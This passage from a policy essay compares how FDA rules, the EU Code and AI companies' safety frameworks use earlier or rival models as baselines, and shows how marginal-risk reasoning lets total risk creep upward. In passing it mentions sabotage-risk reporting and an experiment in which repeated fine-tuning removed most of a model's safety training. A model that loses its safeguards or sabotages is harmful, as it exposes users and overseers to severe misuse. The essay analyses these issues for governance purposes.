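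The FDA can't accept a predicate that it has removed from the market. But if problems with a predicate emerge later, devices already cleared by comparison with it don't automatically lose their clearance. The Code's six-month clause is stricter because it requires the developer of a dependent model to act.

The rules for updating AI devices are closer to the Code. In 2019, the FDA proposed a kind of plan for future changes to a device, and in 2022 Congress gave it the power to approve such plans. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The tests need acceptance criteria, which the FDA reviews before any update.

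Only the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan, can serve as a predicate for another device, so a manufacturer can't move the comparator through a series of unreviewed updates. This procedure also fixes the allowed loss more firmly than the Code does, because the regulator sees the criteria in advance.

### Company rules about earlier models

AI companies' own policies use comparisons mainly to decide when a model needs more analysis. The table covers clauses from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as well as an earlier Anthropic commitment.

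| Clause | Comparator | Allowed difference | Can small steps add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: separate risk analysis for a newly released model | The most capable model whose risks it has publicly analysed | Not "significantly more capable" | Yes, because each newly analysed model can become the comparator |
| Anthropic: lasting changes to safeguards | Practices described in a Risk Report | No significant increase in risk | Yes, from one report to the next |
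| Anthropic: earlier commitment to write sabotage risk reports | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not "clearly exceeding" its capabilities | No, because the comparator is fixed |
| OpenAI: no extra safety measures for fine-tuned, distilled or compressed models | The source model, if OpenAI found it below the "High" capability threshold | No reason to expect a significant increase in capability | Unclear |

Under the first clause, a new model needs a separate analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model already analysed. Anthropic publishes system cards with its models, and these count as public analyses, so a long series of modest upgrades might never trigger a separate analysis. This matters less because Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every publicly deployed model and assesses the risk that remains after safeguards.

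The commitment about Opus 4.5 avoided the problem. Anthropic (2026) explains that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore promised to report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and published a report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Because later models are all compared with Opus 4.5, each upgrade brings them closer to needing a report or takes them further past that point.

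OpenAI's clause applies to models made from one that OpenAI has already found to be below the threshold. It doesn't specify which model to compare against when OpenAI fine-tunes a model that was itself fine-tuned. Under a strict reading, the comparison should be with the original, because the intermediate model has no finding of its own, while under a looser reading each model only has to avoid a significant increase over the one before it.

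The clause also applies only to capability. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, five rounds of ordinary fine-tuning destroyed most of a model's safety training, and that loss wouldn't count as an increase in capability. OpenAI could reply that its framework covers only severe harms, and that a model below the threshold can't contribute much to them even if it never refuses a request. That reply holds only if the original finding stays correct as people find better ways to use the model.

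### Comparing with rivals' models

OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done this, conclude that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

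Fortune (2025) reports that this provision drew criticism when OpenAI announced it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it in September, rating Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities.

Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning "marginal risk analysis", in which it argues that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Google DeepMind took a related position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 3.0, from September 2025, as the successor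 to that version.

Even the EU Code has an exemption that depends on rival models. A model is exempt from the Code's security requirements, which are meant to prevent theft, if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Guarding such a model closely would achieve little, because thieves could get a better one for free. But each time someone releases a stronger open model, more models become exempt without having changed.

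A marginal-risk test has the same moving baseline. Suppose AI systems already create a 1% annual risk of some catastrophe, and ten companies release new models in turn, each allowing its model to raise the existing risk by up to a tenth. After the tenth release, the risk could reach about 2.6%, even though every company can truthfully say it added only a little. This resembles bio-creep, except that the baseline is the whole industry's risk, so no single company has to release a series of worsening models.

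OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this either. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attackers and a rival's stop 90%. OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be more protective. If 1,000 attackers try both models and their chances of success on each are independent, the number who get help from at least one rises from 109 to 181. If everyone who can beat OpenAI's safeguards can also beat the rival's, the number stays at 100. The condition about overall risk is therefore the important one, and judging whether it is met requires knowing how much the two models' weaknesses overlap.

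Defenders of marginal analysis argue that a developer controls only the risk it adds. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects few people and deprives legitimate users of it. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic notes in its policy that this situation has not yet arisen. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, adds that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

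For a single release decision, this argument is sound as long as the rivals' behaviour is fixed, but often it isn't. A company that relaxes its safeguards because of a rival gives the next company a reason to do the same, so a risk that each company treats as unavoidable may partly result from their responses to one another. In its review *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI fears that other companies will use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, although it thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises that a company won't keep.

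Anthropic limits its own use of the argument. It promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. When marginal analysis plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

It also promises that if every competitor with a comparably powerful model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, delaying its own models if necessary. This could raise standards, but the promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that case.

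A developer could reveal the drift by also measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the systems available on a particular date. In the example with ten companies, the last company would then have to report both that its own model added about 0.24 percentage points of risk and that the total risk had risen from 1% to 2.6% since that date.
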